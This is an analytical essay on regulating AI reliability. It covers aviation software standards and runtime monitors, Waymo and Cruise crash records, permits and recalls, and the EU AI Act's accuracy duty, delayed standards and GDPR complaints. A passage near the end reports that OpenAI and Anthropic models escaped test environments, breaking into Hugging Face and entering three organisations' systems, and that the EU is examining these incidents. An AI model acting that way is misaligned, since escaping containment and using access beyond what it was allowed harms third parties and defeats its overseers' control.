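Setting the target by the consequences of failure also works well for AI, and most AI products don't need a target as strict as aviation's. To show with 95% confidence that a customer-service assistant makes a serious error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers, a company needs about 3,000 answers without one. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that even this is demanding. The questions have to be a random sample of real ones, the judge has to be right about each answer, and the result is weak evidence about the next version of the model.

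The aviation industry took 20 years to move from DO-178B to DO-178C. Rushby thinks this slow pace suits aircraft, because they resemble one another and change in large steps 10 or 20 years apart. It would suit few AI products, since new versions of leading models now arrive every few months. This history therefore supports the fear that rules will lag behind the technology.

### What the regulators propose

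The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest towards rules for AI. In March 2024 it published guidance for systems that assist people or work alongside them, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that EASA followed this with its first regulatory proposal in November 2025 and gave the public three months to comment. The proposal sets out general requirements for learned systems. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply these requirements to particular parts of aviation, according to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

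The wider European AI law prompted this work. EASA expects the rules to maintain the current level of safety. In 2026 it also published draft guidance on more advanced automation, where the human user may be far away or absent. The FAA's 2024 roadmap favours small steps, beginning with uses that matter less to safety. It also separates models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, because an approval can hardly cover behaviour the system has not yet learned.

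EASA's 2024 guidance accepts that some risk from a learned model will remain, and suggests that conventional software could monitor the model and take over when necessary. For example, if a learned system were landing an aircraft, a short program could check its commands against limits on speed, height and bank angle, and switch to a conventional autopilot if a command would break one. Engineers can develop both the monitor and the autopilot under DO-178C, because neither uses machine learning.

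This arrangement avoids some of the problems with voting. Rushby points out that if the monitor has no faults, it will work in every situation, including those in which the main system fails. The combined failure rate is therefore at most the main system's failure rate multiplied by the chance that the monitor has a fault. If the learned system gives a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the monitor is faulty, the combined rate is at most 1 in 100 million hours. That is still ten times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure, but far lower than anyone could show for the learned system alone. The makers must also consider false alarms, since a needless switch during a landing could be dangerous.

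The monitor has to be simple to be trusted in this way, so it can enforce only limits that simple software can measure, such as bank angle. Detecting a truck on the runway may require recognising a truck, which usually takes another learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this a central difficulty, and suggest using several different sensors and methods so that the monitor doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them.

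A chatbot has an easier fallback than an aircraft in flight, because the chatbot can decline to answer while the aircraft has to keep flying.

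## Driverless cars under permits and recalls

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a driverless car can stop when something goes wrong, although it may block a fire engine if it stops in the wrong place. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the US industry. Its cars make more than half a million trips a week with nobody at the wheel, and they rely on learned models for most of their perception and steering. A driverless car doesn't need the federal approval that an airliner needs before entering service. Its maker declares that it meets the federal safety standards, which mostly cover things like brakes, lights and airbags.

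### The layers in a Waymo car

Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models "still hallucinate" and that a car has no refresh button. In driving, a hallucination might be an open lane where there is really a row of cones. Axios notes that Waymo also has a commercial reason to make this argument, because rivals such as Tesla are relying on cameras alone and a single model that turns images directly into steering.

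Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's alternative. Cameras read signs and traffic lights, lidar measures shapes and distances with laser pulses, and radar tracks speed. The car also compares what it senses with a detailed stored map. Radar still works in rain and in fog that obscures a camera's view, so these sensors are less likely to fail together than three copies of one model.

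A learned model then proposes a path, and a separate system in the car checks it against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. This resembles the monitor that European regulators suggest for aircraft, except that Waymo's checker itself uses AI, so it could misread a scene in the same way as the model it checks. Neither this post nor Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives figures for how often the checker stops a bad path or lets one through.

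Waymo also limits the areas, weather and types of road in which its cars drive. This is a form of abstention, and an easy one, since the company can tighten the limits without retraining anything. If the main computer fails, a second one can bring the car to a safe stop. The cars also have backup brakes, steering and power supplies, according to Fox News.

When a driverless car can't interpret something, it can send a question to a human agent. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its agents neither drive the cars nor watch them continuously, and that the software may reject their advice. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Other companies use agents differently, and Senator Edward J. Markey's office (2026) complained after an inquiry that the industry discloses very little about the practice.

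One agent can serve 43 cars only if the cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an agent first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), but the requests piled up and cars stood still in traffic. Waymo acknowledged at a city hearing that the backlog also delayed answers on the hotline for emergency crews, according to a summary by SFCTA, the local transport authority.

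Suppose that 1,000 cars each send one question to a remote agent every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. About four agents can keep up. If a power cut makes each car send a question every five minutes, the same cars need 100 agents, more than Waymo had on duty worldwide. The agents are a good backup when a single car needs help, but a power cut can cause many cars to need help at the same time.

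### How the cars compare with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. Over the total distance, that is about 180 injury crashes instead of more than 1,000. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less frequent. The figures include every crash that involved a Waymo car, whoever caused it.

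The human figure, or benchmark, takes some work to build:

1. Waymo's researchers start with police records of crashes in the counties where its cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.
2. They count vehicles in crashes, not crashes. If two drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A single Waymo car should be compared with the second figure.
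3. They add crashes that nobody reported. Federal researchers estimate that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes.
4. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most, since busy streets have more crashes per mile.

These choices affect the result. Without the third step, the reduction would be about 74%. The human benchmark also varies greatly between cities. It is 2.49 in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rates in those cities are 0.86 and 0.67. The difference in human benchmarks is the main reason the reduction is 65% in Los Angeles and 90% in San Francisco.

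*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent check of Waymo's record by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Driverless and human crash records are hard to compare, mainly because driverless car companies had to report almost any contact, even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers don't report about half of their crashes. Waymo corrects for this by adding the missing crashes to the human count. Teoh and colleagues instead read the description of each driverless crash from 2021 to 2024 and removed those they thought a reasonable person wouldn't have reported to the police.

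Only 22% of the 736 crashes from all companies passed that test. They included 64 crashes involving Waymo cars with no human driver, in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure despite the different method. The results agree less closely within individual cities. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human injury crash rate at 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. Their estimate covered the whole urban area, gave no extra weight to busier streets and didn't add unreported crashes. By their count, Waymo's rate for all police-reportable crashes in the city was only 35% lower than the human rate.

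They also found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed, which lowers the injury figures because nobody was inside to be hurt. Waymo responds that crashes in which an airbag went off, which don't depend on who was in the car, also fell by 82%. That seems to answer most of the objection. A harder objection is that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car can beat it and still make mistakes that a careful driver wouldn't. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo compared its cars with recent human-driven models and still found 90% fewer injury claims, but that comparison can also include drunk drivers.

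### Why deaths take longer to judge

In the places and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers had 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or about one every 45 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.1 over that distance, with about a one-in-three chance of having none, so Waymo's record is very weak evidence that its cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes.

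Even 271 million miles are too few to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers would have about six over that distance. If Waymo's cars were half as dangerous and had three, luck could still explain the difference, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. It would take about twice as many miles to bring that chance below 5%. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to judge deaths separately, and for now it counts them together with serious injuries.

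### Permits, crash reports and recalls

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits in stages. A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to put its cars into service. It must complete 50,000 miles at each test stage, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). By Waymo's benchmark, a human driver has an injury crash about once in 265,000 miles, so 50,000 miles is enough to identify a terrible driver but too few to distinguish an average one from a good one. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), decides whether a company may charge fares. It took from January to August 2026 to approve one of Waymo's filings (CPUC, 2026). Arizona and Texas have generally required much less.

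Since 2021 a federal agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, though in June 2025 it exempted the most trivial ones. It doesn't require them to report mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies don't, and *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), points out that nobody can calculate the other companies' national crash rates as a result. The institute asked NHTSA in April to require monthly mileage reports for each location.

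NHTSA also oversees recalls, in which a company reports a safety defect and repairs every affected vehicle. Waymo owns its fleet, so a recall usually means a software update. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in Texas. The company tightened its weather limits the same day and began the recall four days later, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). That recall mostly recorded a repair Waymo had already begun.

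A recall also lets the regulator ask whether the repair worked. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because some had passed stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing. The Austin school district had no part in designing the cars, but it had reason to track these incidents because children were on the buses. It had listed 19 cases, and BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at least five came after the software update meant to fix the problem. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the repair in November 2026.

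### Cruise loses its permits

In 2023 Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was a serious rival to Waymo in San Francisco and had gone through the same permit stages. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared the two using the mileage that California required them to report. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than human drivers in the city, and Cruise's crashed considerably more often. The gap was large, although the comparison covered only about a million Waymo miles and three quarters of a million Cruise miles, and most of the crashes were minor.

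On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a collision is usually a sensible safety layer because it gets the car out of traffic. But the software hadn't detected that a person was under the car, and pulling over made her injuries worse.

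The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It said the company had shown it a video that ended before the dragging, and that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. An inquiry commissioned by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the whole video, apparently over a poor connection, but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In 2024 NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, and at the end of that year General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

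California's staged permits did not keep Cruise, a weaker operator, off the road. The state already had the mileage data that researchers later used to calculate Cruise's high crash rate, but it suspended the permits in response to one terrible crash and a dispute over what the company had disclosed. Crash reporting requirements helped more, because they gave federal officials a reason to ask Cruise for the details.

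### Waymo loses the freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company stopped freeway service and then recalled 3,871 cars. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) counts at least 13 such incidents in California and Arizona. A software update allowed the cars to return to freeways in July.

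The earlier fix didn't solve the problem. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that eight Waymo cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, including three on 5 November near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and officers blocked its way. Waymo restricted where its cars could drive, but three more entered a closure on 9 November. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety".

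The path checker presumably let these cars through. If neither the driving model nor the checker can recognize that cones mean a lane is closed, both may treat it as an unusually empty open lane. Waymo's crash statistics could not have revealed the problem, because none of the cars in the closed lanes hit anything and the statistics exclude freeways. As with near misses in aviation, nobody had an injury to sue over, so the road workers at risk depended on Waymo or a regulator to act.

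The DMV's order was also narrower than the one against Cruise. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) explains that rules the DMV adopted in April 2026 let it restrict part of a service. Waymo could therefore keep running on city streets, where its record is strong. The restriction has no end date. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

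Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 cars. One, over closed freeway lanes, had only a temporary remedy, and the company was still working on a permanent one, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other followed a collision in May at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had correctly stopped for the officer, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove on and hit another vehicle. Waymo finished updating the software for the second recall on 6 November, almost two weeks before filing it.

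### Did the rules make the cars safer?

The case for treating unreliability as an engineering problem is strong. Waymo built lidar and a separate check on the planned path into its robotaxis, though no American rule requires either. Waymo and Cruise also worked in the same city under the same permits, with very different results, so the permits can't explain Waymo's good record. Regulators mostly acted after something had gone wrong, and sometimes after Waymo had already changed its software.

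But without mandatory crash reports, the evidence for the 82% would come largely from Waymo itself. Waymo's own researchers and the IIHS both relied on the federal reports. Counting crashes lets cities, insurers and passengers tell a careful operator from a careless one, though it doesn't prevent crashes by itself. Voluntary mileage figures are a poor substitute, because the companies with the worst rates have the most reason to withhold them. Waymo also gains when regulators remove a bad rival, since people who read about a dragged pedestrian may distrust every driverless car. Some of the harm from Cruise's mistakes therefore fell on its competitors, and Cruise had no reason to take that harm into account.

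On balance, engineering probably produced most of Waymo's safety gain, while the rules made that gain believable and limited the damage from Cruise. Nobody knows how much of the engineering Waymo would have done, or kept up, without a regulator watching.

Comparing crash rates between states doesn't show whether California's permits work. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco Bay Area, compared with 0.56 in Phoenix and 0.52 in Austin, where companies have needed less permission. But San Francisco's streets are harder to drive, and the
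figures come from only about 55 injury crashes in the Bay Area and 52 in Phoenix, so the gap could be due to chance. Waymo also uses largely the same software everywhere, so a repair that California demands will protect people in Arizona too. After the freeway order, Waymo stopped freeway rides in every state (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). That was sensible, but it made it impossible to compare Waymo's freeway driving with and without the ban.

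A better comparison would include several companies that operate only where the rules are light and several that have gone through California's permit process. Comparing just two, such as Tesla and Waymo, would confuse the effect of the rules with the skill of the company. The comparison would also require mileage from every company. If NHTSA made mileage reporting compulsory, researchers could see whether companies with poor crash rates improved faster once the figures were public. If Waymo opened its internal records to outside researchers, they could also learn how often it held back a software version because of its own tests, and how often it did so only after a regulator contacted it.

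## The European Union's legal duty of accuracy and robustness

California can take driverless cars off a freeway, but it sets no limit on how often their software may be wrong. The European Union comes closer to setting one. Article 15 of its AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires certain AI systems to be accurate and robust for as long as people use them. It is the most direct attempt so far to legislate reliability, but no company has to comply yet because the EU postponed the duty in July 2026, a few weeks before it was due to start.

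### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. The instructions for use must declare the system's level of accuracy and the measure used. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and able to withstand attackers who, for example, tamper with its training data.

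The article contains no numbers, because what is appropriate depends on the use. A program that mismarks 5% of exam papers might be acceptable if a teacher reviews every failing grade. A border system that wrongly flagged 5% of travellers would stop 5,000 innocent people out of every 100,000.

The word "consistently" may also require less than it seems to. A bank's credit tool that judges 90% of applicants correctly every month has steady accuracy, but it might still accept an applicant on Monday and reject her on Tuesday on the same documents. The clause on resilience to "inconsistencies" could cover her case, but it includes no method for measuring them. A technical standard could add one, such as a measure of agreement between repeated runs like the one Rabanser and colleagues used. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies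 legal shortcomings in the robustness provisions.

Article 15 also mentions redundancy, including backups and fail-safe plans, as one way to make a system robust. Bloomfield and Rushby want policymakers to mandate similar layers, but here they are optional. The text doesn't require a backup to differ from the main system, so a second copy of the same model might qualify even though it would repeat the same mistakes.

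### Which systems the duty covers

The duty falls on the provider, the Act's word for whoever puts a system on the market under its own name. The provider is often a company that has built a product on somebody else's model.

Many high-risk systems are stand-alone programs for uses that the Act lists. National Law Review mentions employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds biometrics, migration and access to essential services. A system in these fields is exempt from the duty if it poses no significant risk, but its provider must record the reasons. The duty also applies to AI that is a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale.

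Most chatbots fall outside both groups because classification depends largely on the provider's intended use. A general-purpose chatbot that invents a date of death or a refund deadline isn't intended for any of the listed uses. The list includes research tools made for judges but not those made for lawyers, although lawyers have filed hundreds of invented citations. An AI scribe that its maker may approve without an outside assessor, as in Britain's lowest risk class, would not be covered either.

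An employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider must then supply documentation, describe known failures and give technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough to avoid these duties, much as a warning helped OpenAI in *Walters*.

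### How a standard turns the aim into tests

Article 15 states only an aim, so engineers need more detailed standards to work from. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write them, and their joint AI committee, set up in June 2021, drafts them with experts from industry, universities and civil society. The Commission then reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Once a standard is listed, authorities must presume that a provider that follows it complies with the parts of the law it covers, unless they can prove otherwise.

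This resembles the role of DO-178C in aviation. A provider may demonstrate compliance without following the standard, but few would want the expense. Legislators don't have to know how to test a credit tool, and engineers can revise the tests without waiting for a new law. Until a standard exists, however, a provider has little guidance beyond the word "appropriate".

### Three years of missed dates

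The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal. In September 2024 the standards bodies reported "significant delays", according to the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which replaced the first request. The decision set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later, and the standards bodies missed that deadline too.

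CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an "exceptional and temporary" measure, introduced in October, that allowed a draft to skip the final vote if it did well in public consultation. Comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version. According to CMS, several committee members warned that such shortcuts could undermine consensus.

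The next draft to go through consultation covered quality management, the procedures by which a company controls its work. It did not get enough support from the national members and drew 1,288 comments, as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports. The committee revised it, and by July 2026 it had been published as a standard, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet.

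The accuracy and robustness standard is further behind. In February 2026 the committee was about to send a draft to the Commission, before any public consultation. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a listing by the German standards body DIN, dates the draft January 2027. That date may not apply to this standard, because the listing describes transparency and the Luxembourg sheet gives the same number to a transparency standard. The committee may have rearranged the parts.

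If consultation does begin in January, there will be little time to spare. The quality-management standard took up to nine months from the start of consultation to publication. At that pace, the accuracy standard would appear by about October 2027, and the Commission would still have to review it.

### The dates that now apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. It gives two main reasons, that the standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. These are the official dates:

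| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement against general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The Omnibus moved machinery out of the Act's main requirements, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

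Other systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool on 1 December 2027 can therefore keep selling it without meeting Article 15. This gives companies a reason to launch early, and perhaps to put off improvements, since switching to a more accurate model might count as a significant change. Still, developers replace models so often that few AI products are likely to stay the same for long.

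### Was measurement the obstacle?

An opponent of regulation could take the delay as proof that legislators can't require what engineers can't yet measure. Article 15 gives this view some support, because it requires the Commission to encourage new benchmarks and measurement methods. The Commission also called the subject "technically complex and novel" in its 2025 decision.

For some uses, accuracy is hard to measure. An exam board can compare a program's marks with those of experienced examiners. An employer cannot check a hiring tool this way, because it sees how well the people it hired perform but never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. A tool that picks 100 good employees from 1,000 applicants would look excellent even if it had turned away 100 better ones.

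But measurement can't explain the whole delay. The quality-management standard requires no error rate, and it was late too. Member states didn't need a benchmark to appoint an authority, either. A simpler explanation is that the timetable was unrealistic. The Commission made its first request just over three years before the rules were due to apply, and the law's text wasn't final until the second year. The aviation industry, with far more experience, took 20 years to move from one version of its software standard to the next.

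The work therefore seems to have started too late, and the difficulty of measurement seems to have slowed the accuracy standard in particular. A standard could still be useful while the science of measurement is incomplete. It could specify how many times to run each test and require separate figures for wrong answers and abstentions, without setting a pass mark. *Article 41* allows the European Commission, in some circumstances, to write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies can't deliver. The Commission hadn't done so in time for August 2026.

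### Separate rules for general-purpose models

The general-purpose models behind ordinary chatbots come under another part of the Act, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Developers must document these models. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable ones must also test them, assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

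None of these duties requires a model to be accurate in everyday use. A developer could comply even if its model routinely invented birthdays for obscure people, as long as it had the right documents and had dealt with the larger risks. The EU's strictest accuracy rules therefore cover a hiring tool with a few hundred customers but not a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, for which the rules mainly concern documentation and catastrophic risks.

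The first known test of these rules concerns the containment of AI agents rather than fabricated answers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December 2026 that the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. In Anthropic's case, an outside testing partner had mistakenly given Claude real internet access when setting up the test environment, and Claude entered the systems of three organisations, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. The Commission had sent each company two requests for information and received replies on 24 November. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it was still assessing the replies, and it has not fined anyone.

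The companies have a serious legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers a model still under test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official's reply that the rules don't apply during testing, but do once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

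If the Act applies only after an escape, the Commission can punish a company for a weak barrier but can't make it strengthen one beforehand, though the threat of a fine might still encourage companies to build better barriers. Another argument avoids this problem. Article 55 covers risks that arise from developing a model as well as from selling it, so a company that already sells powerful models in Europe may have to assess the risks of its internal research too. The Commission may take this view, since Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during research. If the dispute reaches the EU's courts, judges will have to decide how far the exemption extends.

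### Can a more accurate system mislead people more?

Even if accuracy is measured well, a legal duty of accuracy might have a drawback. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue that as a system gets more facts right, people treat it as an authority and stop checking it, so the remaining errors are more likely to go unnoticed. They call this the accuracy paradox. They add that a chatbot can flatter or manipulate someone without stating anything false, and that widespread reliance on a few systems could narrow the range of views people encounter. An accuracy test would not detect any of these problems. They don't oppose better accuracy, but they think European regulators rely on it too heavily.

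An example shows when the paradox would leave people worse off. Suppose an analyst puts 1,000 questions to a system that gets 100 wrong. She checks 80% of the answers and catches every error among them, so she misses about 20 errors. A better version gets only 40 wrong, but she trusts it more and checks just 10%. She now misses about 36 errors, almost twice as many.

In general, if *e* is the share of answers that are wrong and *u* is the share that nobody checks, the share of errors that get through is

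*e* × *u*.

The improvement backfires only if *u* grows by a larger factor than *e* shrinks. In the example, *u* rose from 20% to 90%, a factor of 4.5, while *e* fell by a factor of 2.5. Because *u* can't exceed 100%, someone who already leaves half of the answers unchecked can at most double that share, so she will gain from any version that makes fewer than half as many errors. Someone who never checks the answers gains from any reduction in errors.

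The paradox is therefore a greater danger for careful professionals than for casual users. This matters for Article 15 because many of the systems it covers assist an official, a recruiter or a doctor who is supposed to review the output. The arithmetic also leaves out people who begin to trust an improved system with more dangerous tasks. Li and colleagues draw on existing literature and don't measure how much checking declines as accuracy improves. The decline probably varies a lot between jobs.

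Defenders of the Act can reasonably reply that it requires human oversight of high-risk systems as well as accuracy, and that its oversight rules specifically mention the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Declared accuracy figures should help too, because a recruiter who reads that a tool is wrong about one applicant in ten has a reason to keep checking. But the experience of hospitals and law firms suggests that telling people to stay alert has a limited effect.

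A more practical response is to define accuracy well. A standard that counted only right answers would reward guessing, as most benchmarks do. If it also penalised wrong answers, providers would have a reason to build systems that abstain, and users would know from each abstention exactly where to check. Li and colleagues similarly propose, among other things, that models express uncertainty.

### False statements as inaccurate personal data

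People whom a chatbot describes inaccurately can already use an older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take reasonable steps to correct or erase errors. It applies whether or not a system is high-risk, and the Omnibus leaves it unchanged on this point. Its maximum fine, 4% of worldwide turnover, is higher than the maximum for general-purpose models.

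The Vienna campaign group noyb argues that a chatbot's false statements about people breach this duty. In one of its cases, which Li and colleagues cite, a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT about himself, and it invented a story that he had murdered his children. An earlier noyb complaint concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block information about him but could not correct the date.

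The GDPR judges accuracy by the purpose for which an organisation uses the data. A developer can reply that its language model isn't a register of facts about people, and that its purpose is to generate plausible text, which it warns users to verify. This argument works well for a short story but badly for a direct question about a real person, because companies advertise chatbots partly for answering such questions. Some authorities already connect the GDPR with engineering. Li and colleagues describe guidance in which Sweden's data protection authority suggests retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review as ways to reduce false output.

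Complaining to an authority costs nothing and doesn't require proof of financial loss, so this route could address some of the small harms that rarely lead to lawsuits. But somebody has to discover the false statement first. The law also protects only living people, so it doesn't cover a false claim about a botanist who died in the nineteenth century, an invented court case or a wrong dose of medicine. And a company can settle one complaint by blocking one name, just as Google could correct its summaries about one Munich publisher without checking the rest.

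### Effects on error rates

Nobody can yet show that Article 15 has reduced errors, because it hasn't applied to any system. Some companies may have improved their products in anticipation. The European Union mentions a compliance burden "heavier than expected", which suggests that companies were spending money to comply, but not that their systems made fewer mistakes. The rules for general-purpose models have been enforceable for only four months and don't target everyday errors. Developers also sell largely the same models worldwide, so it's difficult to compare Europe with other places.

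The accuracy figures that Article 15 will require from the providers it covers could eventually provide some evidence. In Texas, by contrast, a company could avoid scrutiny of its error rate by not advertising one. The European figures will be hard to compare until a standard defines them, and they will go to the bank or employer that uses the system rather than to the person it is used to assess.

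Researchers will also need figures from before the duty begins, but nobody has been required to record them. If the Commission wants to know in 2030 whether Article 15 worked, it should have independent testers measure a sample of hiring and credit tools now and repeat the tests after December 2027.
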